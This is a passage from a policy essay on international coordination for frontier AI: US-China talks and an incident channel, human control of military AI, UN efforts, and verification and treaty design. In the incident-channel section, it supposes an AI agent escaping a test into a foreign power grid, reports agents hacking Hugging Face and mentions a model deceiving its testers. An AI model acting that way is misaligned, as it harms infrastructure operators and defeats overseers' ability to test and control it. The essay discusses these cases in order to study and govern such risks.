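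The United States and Britain, two of the most important countries in AI, declined to sign the statement, even though it committed its signatories to little. The American vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. The British government said the statement lacked "practical clarity" about global governance and did too little on national security. Critics suspected that Britain was really following Washington, which the government denied.

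The next summit won wider support. In February 2026 nearly ninety countries and international organisations, including the United States, Britain and China, endorsed the New Delhi declaration. They agreed that everyone should share in AI's benefits, and they supported voluntary projects on access to AI, workers' skills and scientific research. The declaration said little about the catastrophic risks that had dominated Bletchley.

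American officials had not changed their minds about regulation. Michael Kratsios, who led the US delegation, told the same summit that the administration totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States endorsed the declaration anyway, which was consistent with that position because the declaration imposed no obligations. That month, neither the United States nor China signed the A Coruña declaration on military AI, which covered actions their armed forces might want to take.

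### What the two presidents agreed in 2026

The Trump administration rejected global governance but still held talks with China, which the two presidents were describing differently in public by September 2026. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reports that on the morning of Xi's visit to the White House, Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China took the same position. "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" he added, referring to the Justice Department. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said the two countries should ensure that AI's development is "always under human control". The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes this as the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

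Over the next two days, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but they did not agree on what to call the subject. The Trump administration prefers "super intelligence", or SI, and the White House said that both sides had agreed to use the term, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which match closely except that the Chinese one uses "AI" wherever the American one uses "SI".

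AI researchers usually use "superintelligence" only for systems that far surpass people at almost everything. If an "SI incident" had to involve such a system, governments might have nothing to report through the channel for years. The White House seems to mean AI of any kind, and officials discussing the channel have talked about models that companies are building now. But a government could cite the narrower meaning to avoid disclosing an embarrassing failure. After the presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump had said they were both very interested in superintelligence, without defining it.

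The November accounts differ more than the September ones. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said the two sides saw a need for some "joint guardrails". The Chinese account is *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, ed., 2026), a report from the state news agency Xinhua.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account | Left undefined |
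|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue (September) | To exchange views on the "risks and benefits" of SI | The same, for AI | Which risks, and whether the talks should lead to anything |
| Incident channel (September) | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" | What counts as an incident, how soon to report it, and how much to disclose |
| Guardrails (November) | Trump said the two countries needed some | No mention | What they would restrict, and who would enforce them |
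| Human control (November) | The Treasury Secretary expected talks on keeping "human judgment firmly in command" | Xi said both countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control" | Which humans, and control over what |
| Military decisions (November) | The Treasury Secretary said the presidents had agreed to keep humans involved | No mention | What "involved" and "major" mean |

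Xinhua attributes the line about human control to Xi and does not suggest that Trump agreed to it. It reports that Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) adds that Trump warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. He could hold that view and still want joint guardrails if, as in September, he thought of a guardrail as prosecutors enforcing existing law. Xi could welcome the word "guardrails" while wanting much more than that.

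### Three versions of one military promise

The most striking claim about Shenzhen came the day after, from Scott Bessent, the American Treasury Secretary. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes his television interview, in which he described the agreement in three ways:

- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes";
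- SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
- no "major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

These promises require human involvement in different decisions. With the radar-hunting munition, the first version may require someone to be involved when the munition picks a particular radar. The second would probably let the munition choose by itself, since destroying one radar is hardly a major action. The third requires a person only at the start, so once a human had ordered an invasion, AI could choose thousands of targets without breaking it.

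Bessent's off-the-cuff interview remarks are the best text available, though it would be unfair to read them as if they were a treaty. The White House published *President Trump Brings Home Billions in Economic Growth and Strengthens America’s Security* (2026) on the day of the interview, but *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (Voice of America, 2026) reports that the military agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. More than a week after the summit, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

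The presidents may well have agreed on something like this. Xi had been asking for human control in public, and the 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons was a precedent. But China's own account oddly left out a concession it had wanted. Perhaps the conversation was looser than Bessent made it sound, or perhaps China's armed forces did not want a written promise any more than America's did. That same month in Geneva, the United States and Russia resisted binding rules on autonomous weapons, which would have given other governments a say in what "human control" meant.

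### A warning channel, so far on paper

The incident channel differs from the other agreements because two governments can run a warning line without agreeing on whether AI might escape human control or whether anyone should slow it down. They need people to answer, a secure connection, a message format both sides understand and an occasional test.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the purpose was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). For example, if an American company's AI agent broke out of a test and into the network of a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing would see an intrusion from the United States and have to decide, perhaps within hours, whether it was an attack. A message admitting that the agent was American and had got loose by accident could prevent a dangerous response. A government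 that had attacked on purpose might say the same thing, so the message would need to include details that Chinese engineers could check, such as how to shut the agent out.

This case is plausible after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face. It also shows why the definition of an incident matters. Roytburg reports that in September Bessent proposed notifications about AI incidents related to national security. By November he was talking about "serious incidents", and EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that he wanted each side to warn about incidents involving its own models. It is unclear whether that would include a Chinese model that criminals in a third country had downloaded and used to attack an American hospital. Bessent has complained about Chinese models in cyberattacks, so the question is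 likely to come up. A model that deceived its testers inside a laboratory would be an even harder case, because reporting it would reveal to a rival what the model could do.

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. The comparison is more encouraging than it looks, because Washington and Moscow built their link before defining specific occasions for using it. Their 1963 agreement left "emergency" undefined, but its annex specified the cable route, the backup radio circuit and the teleprinters, and operators sent test messages around the clock. The two countries defined some of these occasions in 1971, when they agreed to notify each other at once of certain nuclear accidents.

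However, a line is useful only if someone answers it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the September summit also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications. This suggests that both governments know the existing links need attention.

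The US-China dialogue on AI has been modest so far. Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng met in New York shortly before the September summit. China's commerce ministry called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI, though their officials had also met about AI in Geneva in May 2024. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchange as part of talks on trade and the economy. That may have made it easier to arrange, but trade officials are an unusual choice for handling an emergency such as a runaway AI agent. China later described the dialogue as an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

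EconoTimes found that, as of 17 November, public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting two days later mentions neither the channel nor the dialogue, although another exchange was due by then under the September texts. The presidents' conversation may have been that exchange. There is no public sign that anyone has sent a test message. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

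### The UN's panel and the call for red lines

The United Nations has tried to include everyone else. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel is to produce a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" summary of the evidence each year, and its remit excludes military AI. The Assembly scheduled the first Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. Governments and others can compare experience at the Dialogue, but it cannot make rules.

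The United States objected even to this. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. In September Trump told the General Assembly that his country rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Meanwhile, China launched its own forum in July, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

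The UN Security Council discussed AI on 23 September 2026, the day before Xi's remarks at the White House. Roytburg points out that Xi's words closely followed what speakers had told the Council. Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". Meeting that standard would require developers to prove that AI remains under human control, and nobody yet knows quite how they would do it. Pakistan's foreign minister wanted to "retain human judgment and control". Pakistan, a founding member of China's new organisation, also warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", apparently referring to American chip controls.

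Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed to the Council that governments start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then build systems to verify one another's promises, and finally a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. The United States and China have started with an alert channel, the kind of step Amodei put last, and have made no commitments that could be verified.

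A year earlier, on 22 September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and over 70 organisations had asked governments to go further and reach an international agreement on "red lines" for AI, meaning things that no one may build AI to do or let it do. They wanted the agreement by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". The organisers gave examples, including AI in command of nuclear weapons and systems that copy themselves without human approval, but left the choice of lines to governments.

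With less than four weeks to go, governments have made no such agreement. The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons resembles one of the proposed lines, but only two countries made that promise and neither can enforce it. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen talks would resemble another if it were put in writing. Amodei's example looks easiest because the Biological Weapons Convention has banned such weapons since 1975, however they are designed. But the convention has no inspection system, so a new ban on using AI to design them would add little unless governments also agreed to inspections.

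## Whether ambiguity helps or harms coordination on frontier AI

Ambiguity probably helps governments start cooperating on frontier AI, but it is likely to do harm once they have to accept limits. Rivals can share an aim without agreeing on the reasons for it. But if they measure a limit differently, they may accuse each other of cheating even when both comply by their own measures. The reasons they never agreed on also matter again when someone proposes lifting the limit.

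### What loose wording can buy

In July 2026 the UN brought its 193 member states to Geneva for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, one of several meetings described in Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). The Dialogue cannot make rules, which probably makes it easier for governments that reject one another's rules to attend. Chatham House, a British think tank, warns that the UN's search for consensus could reduce AI talks to the lowest common denominator, but accepts that such efforts signal a willingness to talk and can lead to further cooperation. As the Brookings title suggests, meeting did not bring Washington and Beijing closer that summer.

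Loose wording also better suits a technology that changes faster than treaties do. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a trend in which the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year. If governments capped training computation at a fixed amount and the trend continued, then after three years developers could stay under the cap and still train models that would have needed 27 times as much computation when the cap was set. A promise not to train "dangerously capable" models would not go out of date in this way.

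Vague promises may also give trust time to grow. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that considers superintelligence a threat to human survival, and they eventually want strict limits. But their hypothetical scenario starts with a joint declaration by the United States and China on responsible development. The two countries then set up secure channels, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential systems and announce large training runs in advance. They negotiate limits only after taking these steps, so each government can see whether the other keeps small promises before it has to rely on large ones. Past negotiations have had mixed results. The ozone negotiators moved from a loose convention to firm limits, while the weapons talks in Geneva have gone on for more than a decade without producing a treaty.

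### The case for functional equivalence

Some researchers go further and argue that governments do not need a common rule at all. In *Pragmatic pluralism*, a report from Cambridge University's AI and Geopolitics Project, Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025) defend functional equivalence, the claim that different rules can serve the same purpose. They collected 327 documents that four international bodies published between 2015 and 2024: 72 from the trade forum APEC, 85 from the Southeast Asian group ASEAN, 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. They used a language model to help sort the documents by theme, then checked the quotations and developed the themes by hand. All four bodies prioritized the same ten themes, including digital transformation, gender equality, education and climate policy.

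The report's treatment of transparency illustrates the argument. The last column below applies each approach to a borrower whose bank used AI to refuse her a loan.

| Body | How it achieves transparency, according to Turobov and colleagues | What the borrower would get |
|---|---|---|
| APEC | Policymakers consider where AI should help with decisions, and people keep the final authority | Some assurance that an official thought about it |
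| ASEAN | People learn when an AI system plays a part in a decision | A notice that AI was involved |
| African Union | AI systems fit African cultures and aspirations | Perhaps an explanation in familiar terms |
| G20 | Governments follow shared, non-binding principles | Nothing definite |

In *Beyond the AI arms race*, a later essay that draws on 1,041 documents, Turobov (2026) writes that all four approaches achieve "the same core outcome", in which people can examine, contest and correct the decisions that affect them. The quotations in the 2025 report do not support this. ASEAN's notice might prompt the borrower to complain, but it would not tell her why the bank refused her. None of the four approaches clearly entitles her to an account of which data counted against her, which is what the EU's Court of Justice gave the Austrian woman who was refused a phone contract.

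Policy documents show what officials chose to write about. To show that people in each region are equally protected, researchers would need to follow them through the process, which the Cambridge project did not do. For example, researchers could count how many of a thousand wrongly refused borrowers in each region got the decision reversed.

The word "equivalent" also changes meaning within the report. APEC and the G20 want data to flow across borders, while the African Union wants states to control the data that passes through their networks. Turobov and colleagues concede that nobody could merge these approaches into one framework, but call them functionally equivalent because each organization's approach solves the problem its own members face. By that test, any two policies are equivalent if each suits the government that chose it.

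Turobov has a better argument about durability. If institutions reach similar priorities without negotiating, there is no deal for a change of government or a diplomatic quarrel to break. But the four bodies were not fully independent, since the G20 drew its AI principles from the OECD's. Keeping climate or education on an agenda is also not very demanding. None of the ten shared themes is about dangerous capabilities or loss of control, so the evidence has little bearing on frontier AI.

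*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the EU and nineteen other jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own "converge on form, but diverge on force". Schwab and colleagues examined individual provisions on systemic risk assessment, model evaluation, prohibitions and the reporting of serious incidents. Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions on at least three of these topics, so a count of topics alone would suggest agreement. But only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, and outside the EU no jurisdiction legally required a developer to evaluate its model. Almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had the power to act on what they found.

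Functional equivalence is still a good idea where outsiders can check the result. One country might license its data centres and another might own them, and both could keep every training run below an agreed size without copying each other's laws.

### Middle powers that gain from ambiguity

Countries caught between the United States and China can use ambiguity to their advantage. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026) argues that because outsiders cannot see how AI systems work, the great powers cannot easily verify each other's claims. They have to rely on audits, certificates and go-betweens, which gives influence to capable countries that have not firmly chosen a side.

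Tran describes three ways of using that position. South Korea delays choosing a side. It is an American ally, but more than half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024. When the United States began restricting exports of chip-making equipment in 2022, the South Korean government avoided fully siding with either country and obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep equipping their Chinese factories. Singapore works with each power on separate tasks and offers audit and certification schemes that companies from either side can use. India promotes broad aims such as "AI for All", and as host of the G20 in 2023 it steered the discussion towards development and inclusion.

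Tran does not claim that the three governments planned all this, and presents the cases as a first exploration. The cases show fairly well how ambiguity can help the country that uses it, which is different from helping countries coordinate. South Korea bought time for its chipmakers, but this depended on waivers that, by 2025, American officials were threatening to revoke. If every government waited to see whose rules would win, there would be no common rules to join. The South Korean case is also more about ambiguous loyalties than ambiguous wording, so it offers little guidance on drafting a treaty.

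### What loose wording can cost

A government can sign a vague promise, do very little and still claim to comply, much as several governments did with the optional terms of the Paris Principles on human rights institutions. This is worse for frontier AI than for many other subjects because one careless developer could harm people in countries that kept their promises.

A vague agreement may also give ministers a reason to delay a law, as critics of the early AI principles feared. This is plausible but hard to prove, since we cannot observe what law ministers would have proposed without the agreement.

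For rivals, the most important harm from ambiguity is suspicion. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that some governments may see an advantage in cheating, and recommends verification because goodwill is not enough. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors, is a discouraging precedent. According to Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, the United States has accused Russia and North Korea of violating the convention, and Russia has accused the United States. Some accusations of this kind are true, and Boris Yeltsin, as president of Russia, admitted to a violation. But without inspections, an innocent government has no good way to clear itself.

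### How two honest states can fall out

Suppose two states agree to limit the training of AI models, both comply, and each inspects the other every three months. If an inspection wrongly finds a breach 5% of the time, the chance of at least one false accusation in each round of inspections is 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, and the first comes after about two and a half years on average. If the error rate is 20%, the chance rises to 36% and the average wait falls to about eight months.

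The percentages are invented, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate never changes and that nobody can appeal. Different arrangements would change the result a good deal.

| Arrangement | Rounds with a false accusation | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Two states, 5% error rate | 9.75% | About 10 rounds |
| Two states, 20% error rate | 36% | About 3 rounds |
| 20% error rate, but a forum clears four in five wrong findings | 7.8% | About 13 rounds |
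| 5% error rate, and a second, independent check must agree | 0.5% | About 200 rounds |
| Ten states, 5% error rate | 40% | 2 or 3 rounds |

A clearer definition is one way to get from 20% to 5%. Inspectors will disagree less about whether a training run used more than a stated number of operations than about whether it was "dangerously large". But a number helps only if inspectors can measure it. Scher and colleagues give the 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons as an example of a cap that avoids disputes over wording. The Reagan administration still accused the Soviet Union of likely violations in the 1980s, because it had to estimate the size of the explosions from seismic waves.

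Surprisingly, two states with a vague definition and a good forum for settling disputes would fall out slightly less often than two with a precise definition and no forum. This fits the history of the EU's right to an explanation, which was badly worded but had a court to settle disputes over it.

In theory, a second check helps even more, but the estimated benefit is too optimistic because whatever misled the first inspectors may also mislead the next ones. A second check also lets more cheating go undetected. If each inspection catches a real cheat 80% of the time, requiring two to agree lowers the detection rate to 64%. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests responding to an unclear finding with a closer investigation of the particular site or staff, or with more intrusive tests if the other state cooperates. A state could also pause its declared computing clusters,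 which would show that they were not being used for a violation but could be very expensive.

### Where three proposals are precise

Researchers have drafted or studied several kinds of agreement on frontier AI, and they leave different things open.

| Proposal | Precise | Open |
|---|---|---|
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | Size limits on training, which computers to monitor, deadlines for answering complaints, 12 months' notice to leave | When to lift the limits, and what evidence justifies an attack on a violator |
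| Finke's recommendation | A limit on training computation, a five-year term, 4 months' notice to leave | What would make it safe to relax the limit |
| A general convention followed by protocols | The procedure for adding protocols | The limits themselves, until a protocol sets them |

Under Scher and colleagues' draft, governments would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². The ban is strict enough to rule out DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, which took about four times the permitted amount. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility.

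The draft defines superintelligence, a vague term, as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. No inspector could safely test for that ability, so under the draft, anyone who exceeds the limits without permission is assumed to be trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors therefore have to count operations but never have to decide what superintelligence is.

The agreement's complaint procedure is less reassuring. A government that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify the matter within five days. If that fails, the complaint goes to an Executive Council, which at first has two members, the United States and China. The council needs consensus even to order a surprise inspection, so either country could block an inspection of itself. Both could still rely on their own intelligence services, but the council could easily deadlock over a dispute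 between them, which is the kind the agreement most needs to handle.

The draft also allows "protective actions", including sabotage and military strikes, where there is "credible evidence" that someone is violating the main limits or is about to. Scher and colleagues argue that stating this threat openly makes it a better deterrent, and the draft requires states to try other measures first except in emergencies. But a trigger for using force seems the worst place for an ambiguous word, and "credible" is about as open as the "serious consequences" in Resolution 1441. In the example above, even honest states would sometimes appear guilty.

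Finke starts from a similar limit on computation and asks how it should end. None of the treaties Finke surveys on nuclear weapons, warships, climate and ozone specifies what would show that it had done its job and could lapse. They mostly set rules for a state that wants to leave early. Finke grades several possible conditions for relaxing an AI limit and finds a conflict between *accuracy* (the condition tracks the real danger) and *verifiability* (everyone can tell when it has been met). A fixed date is easy to verify but has nothing to do with whether AI has become safe. Progress in safety research is a better guide to the danger, but people will argue about whether there has been enough.

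Finke therefore recommends imposing the limit immediately and giving a new organisation five years to propose the conditions for relaxing it. He recommends a notice period of four months because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken that long, and members would need time to respond if an outsider started to catch up. Scher and colleagues chose twelve months so that a departing state could hand over or disable its chips under supervision. Both periods are clear, but Finke's protects a member that fears being overtaken by an outsider, while the longer one protects everyone else from the member that leaves.

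Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, review many such proposals and show that supporters of a precise limit can still disagree widely about the number. Four proposals would begin regulation at 10²¹, 10²³, 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ operations, so the highest threshold is 10,000 times the lowest. Scholefield and colleagues' own plan would let a network of government safety institutes pause development if the risks were "unacceptable", a word that the EU's legislators and standards committee both declined to define.

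### Whether a convention would be fast enough

A general convention followed by protocols is the most familiar of the three routes, and governments could start on it soonest. The ozone negotiators took two and a half years to get from their convention to a protocol with limits, which is quick for a treaty. At the rate Scher and colleagues cite, the computation needed to train a given model would fall to about a sixteenth in that time. Finke puts China's best models only about seven months behind America's, so the technical lead that shaped a country's negotiating position could disappear long before the protocol was ready.

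Conditions for the ozone talks were also unusually favourable, and the same sequence was slower and less successful for climate change. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) outlined institutions modelled on nuclear ones and expected that building them could take years or decades, though he thought the first steps had already been taken. METR's study of Anthropic suggests that AI has since begun to speed up AI research. A convention that postponed all its limits would probably be too slow to address the dangers its supporters have in mind.

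Negotiators could save some time by listing the protocols and their timetables in the convention itself, as advised in Scholefield and colleagues' review, so that they don't spend a year arguing about what to negotiate next. Finke proposes reversing the ozone sequence, setting limits first and leaving the difficult terms for later, because AI develops much faster than the ozone layer thins. This would be quicker once governments had agreed to it, but it requires the most political will at the beginning, and Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for their own agreement does not exist.

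Governments can agree on a number and on a fast way to change it, which weakens the argument that fixed numbers become outdated as technology advances. In Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body could change the training limit immediately in an urgent case, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the Executive Council approved it. Other proposals in Scholefield and colleagues' review would have officials reconsider the threshold every year or every couple of months.

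Governments that are not ready to accept limits could still make narrow, precise promises that require little trust, such as announcing any training run above a certain size or reporting specified kinds of incident within a day. The incident channel that the United States and China announced in September would be a natural place to start if the two countries defined what counts as an incident.

### Which commitments can stay open

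Two governments that want to stop anyone from training models above a certain size can leave their aims fairly general and their reasons unspoken. One may fear that terrorists will use such a model to make a pathogen, while the other fears losing control of its own companies. They can also use different methods at home, such as licences in one country and direct instructions to state laboratories in the other, as long as both keep records that an inspector can read.

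They have much less freedom to leave the limit itself vague. Researchers disagree about whether a count of training operations should include the later stages, in which developers refine a finished model. If one government counts those stages and the other does not, they could honestly report different totals for the same model. The governments also need to settle which events oblige someone to act, and who may inspect what and how quickly. They need clear terms for exit too, because if one government can leave overnight, its rival has a reason to prepare for a sudden withdrawal.

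This division fits most of the evidence, but the reasons for a limit are hard to separate from the terms of exit. Finke points out that to write an accurate condition for relaxing a limit, the parties must agree on why they adopted it. Suppose one government joined because it feared rogue AI and the other because it feared mass unemployment. They have no dispute for four years, until researchers develop a convincing way to control advanced models. The first government now wants to lift the limit, but the second does not, because its workers' jobs are no safer than before. Neither has cheated or misread the text. They made what Sunstein would call an agreement on particulars, which worked until they had to decide whether the limit was still needed.

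If they had tried to agree on their reasons at the start, they might never have signed. They could agree on a procedure instead, but then much depends on what happens if the procedure fails. Finke's agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree on conditions or an extension, so a government that wants to be free of the limit can wait for it to expire. Scher and colleagues' agreement has no end date, and either member of the Executive Council can keep the limit in place by vetoing changes. The negotiators would still have to argue about which default to choose, but they could do that without first agreeing on what they feared.
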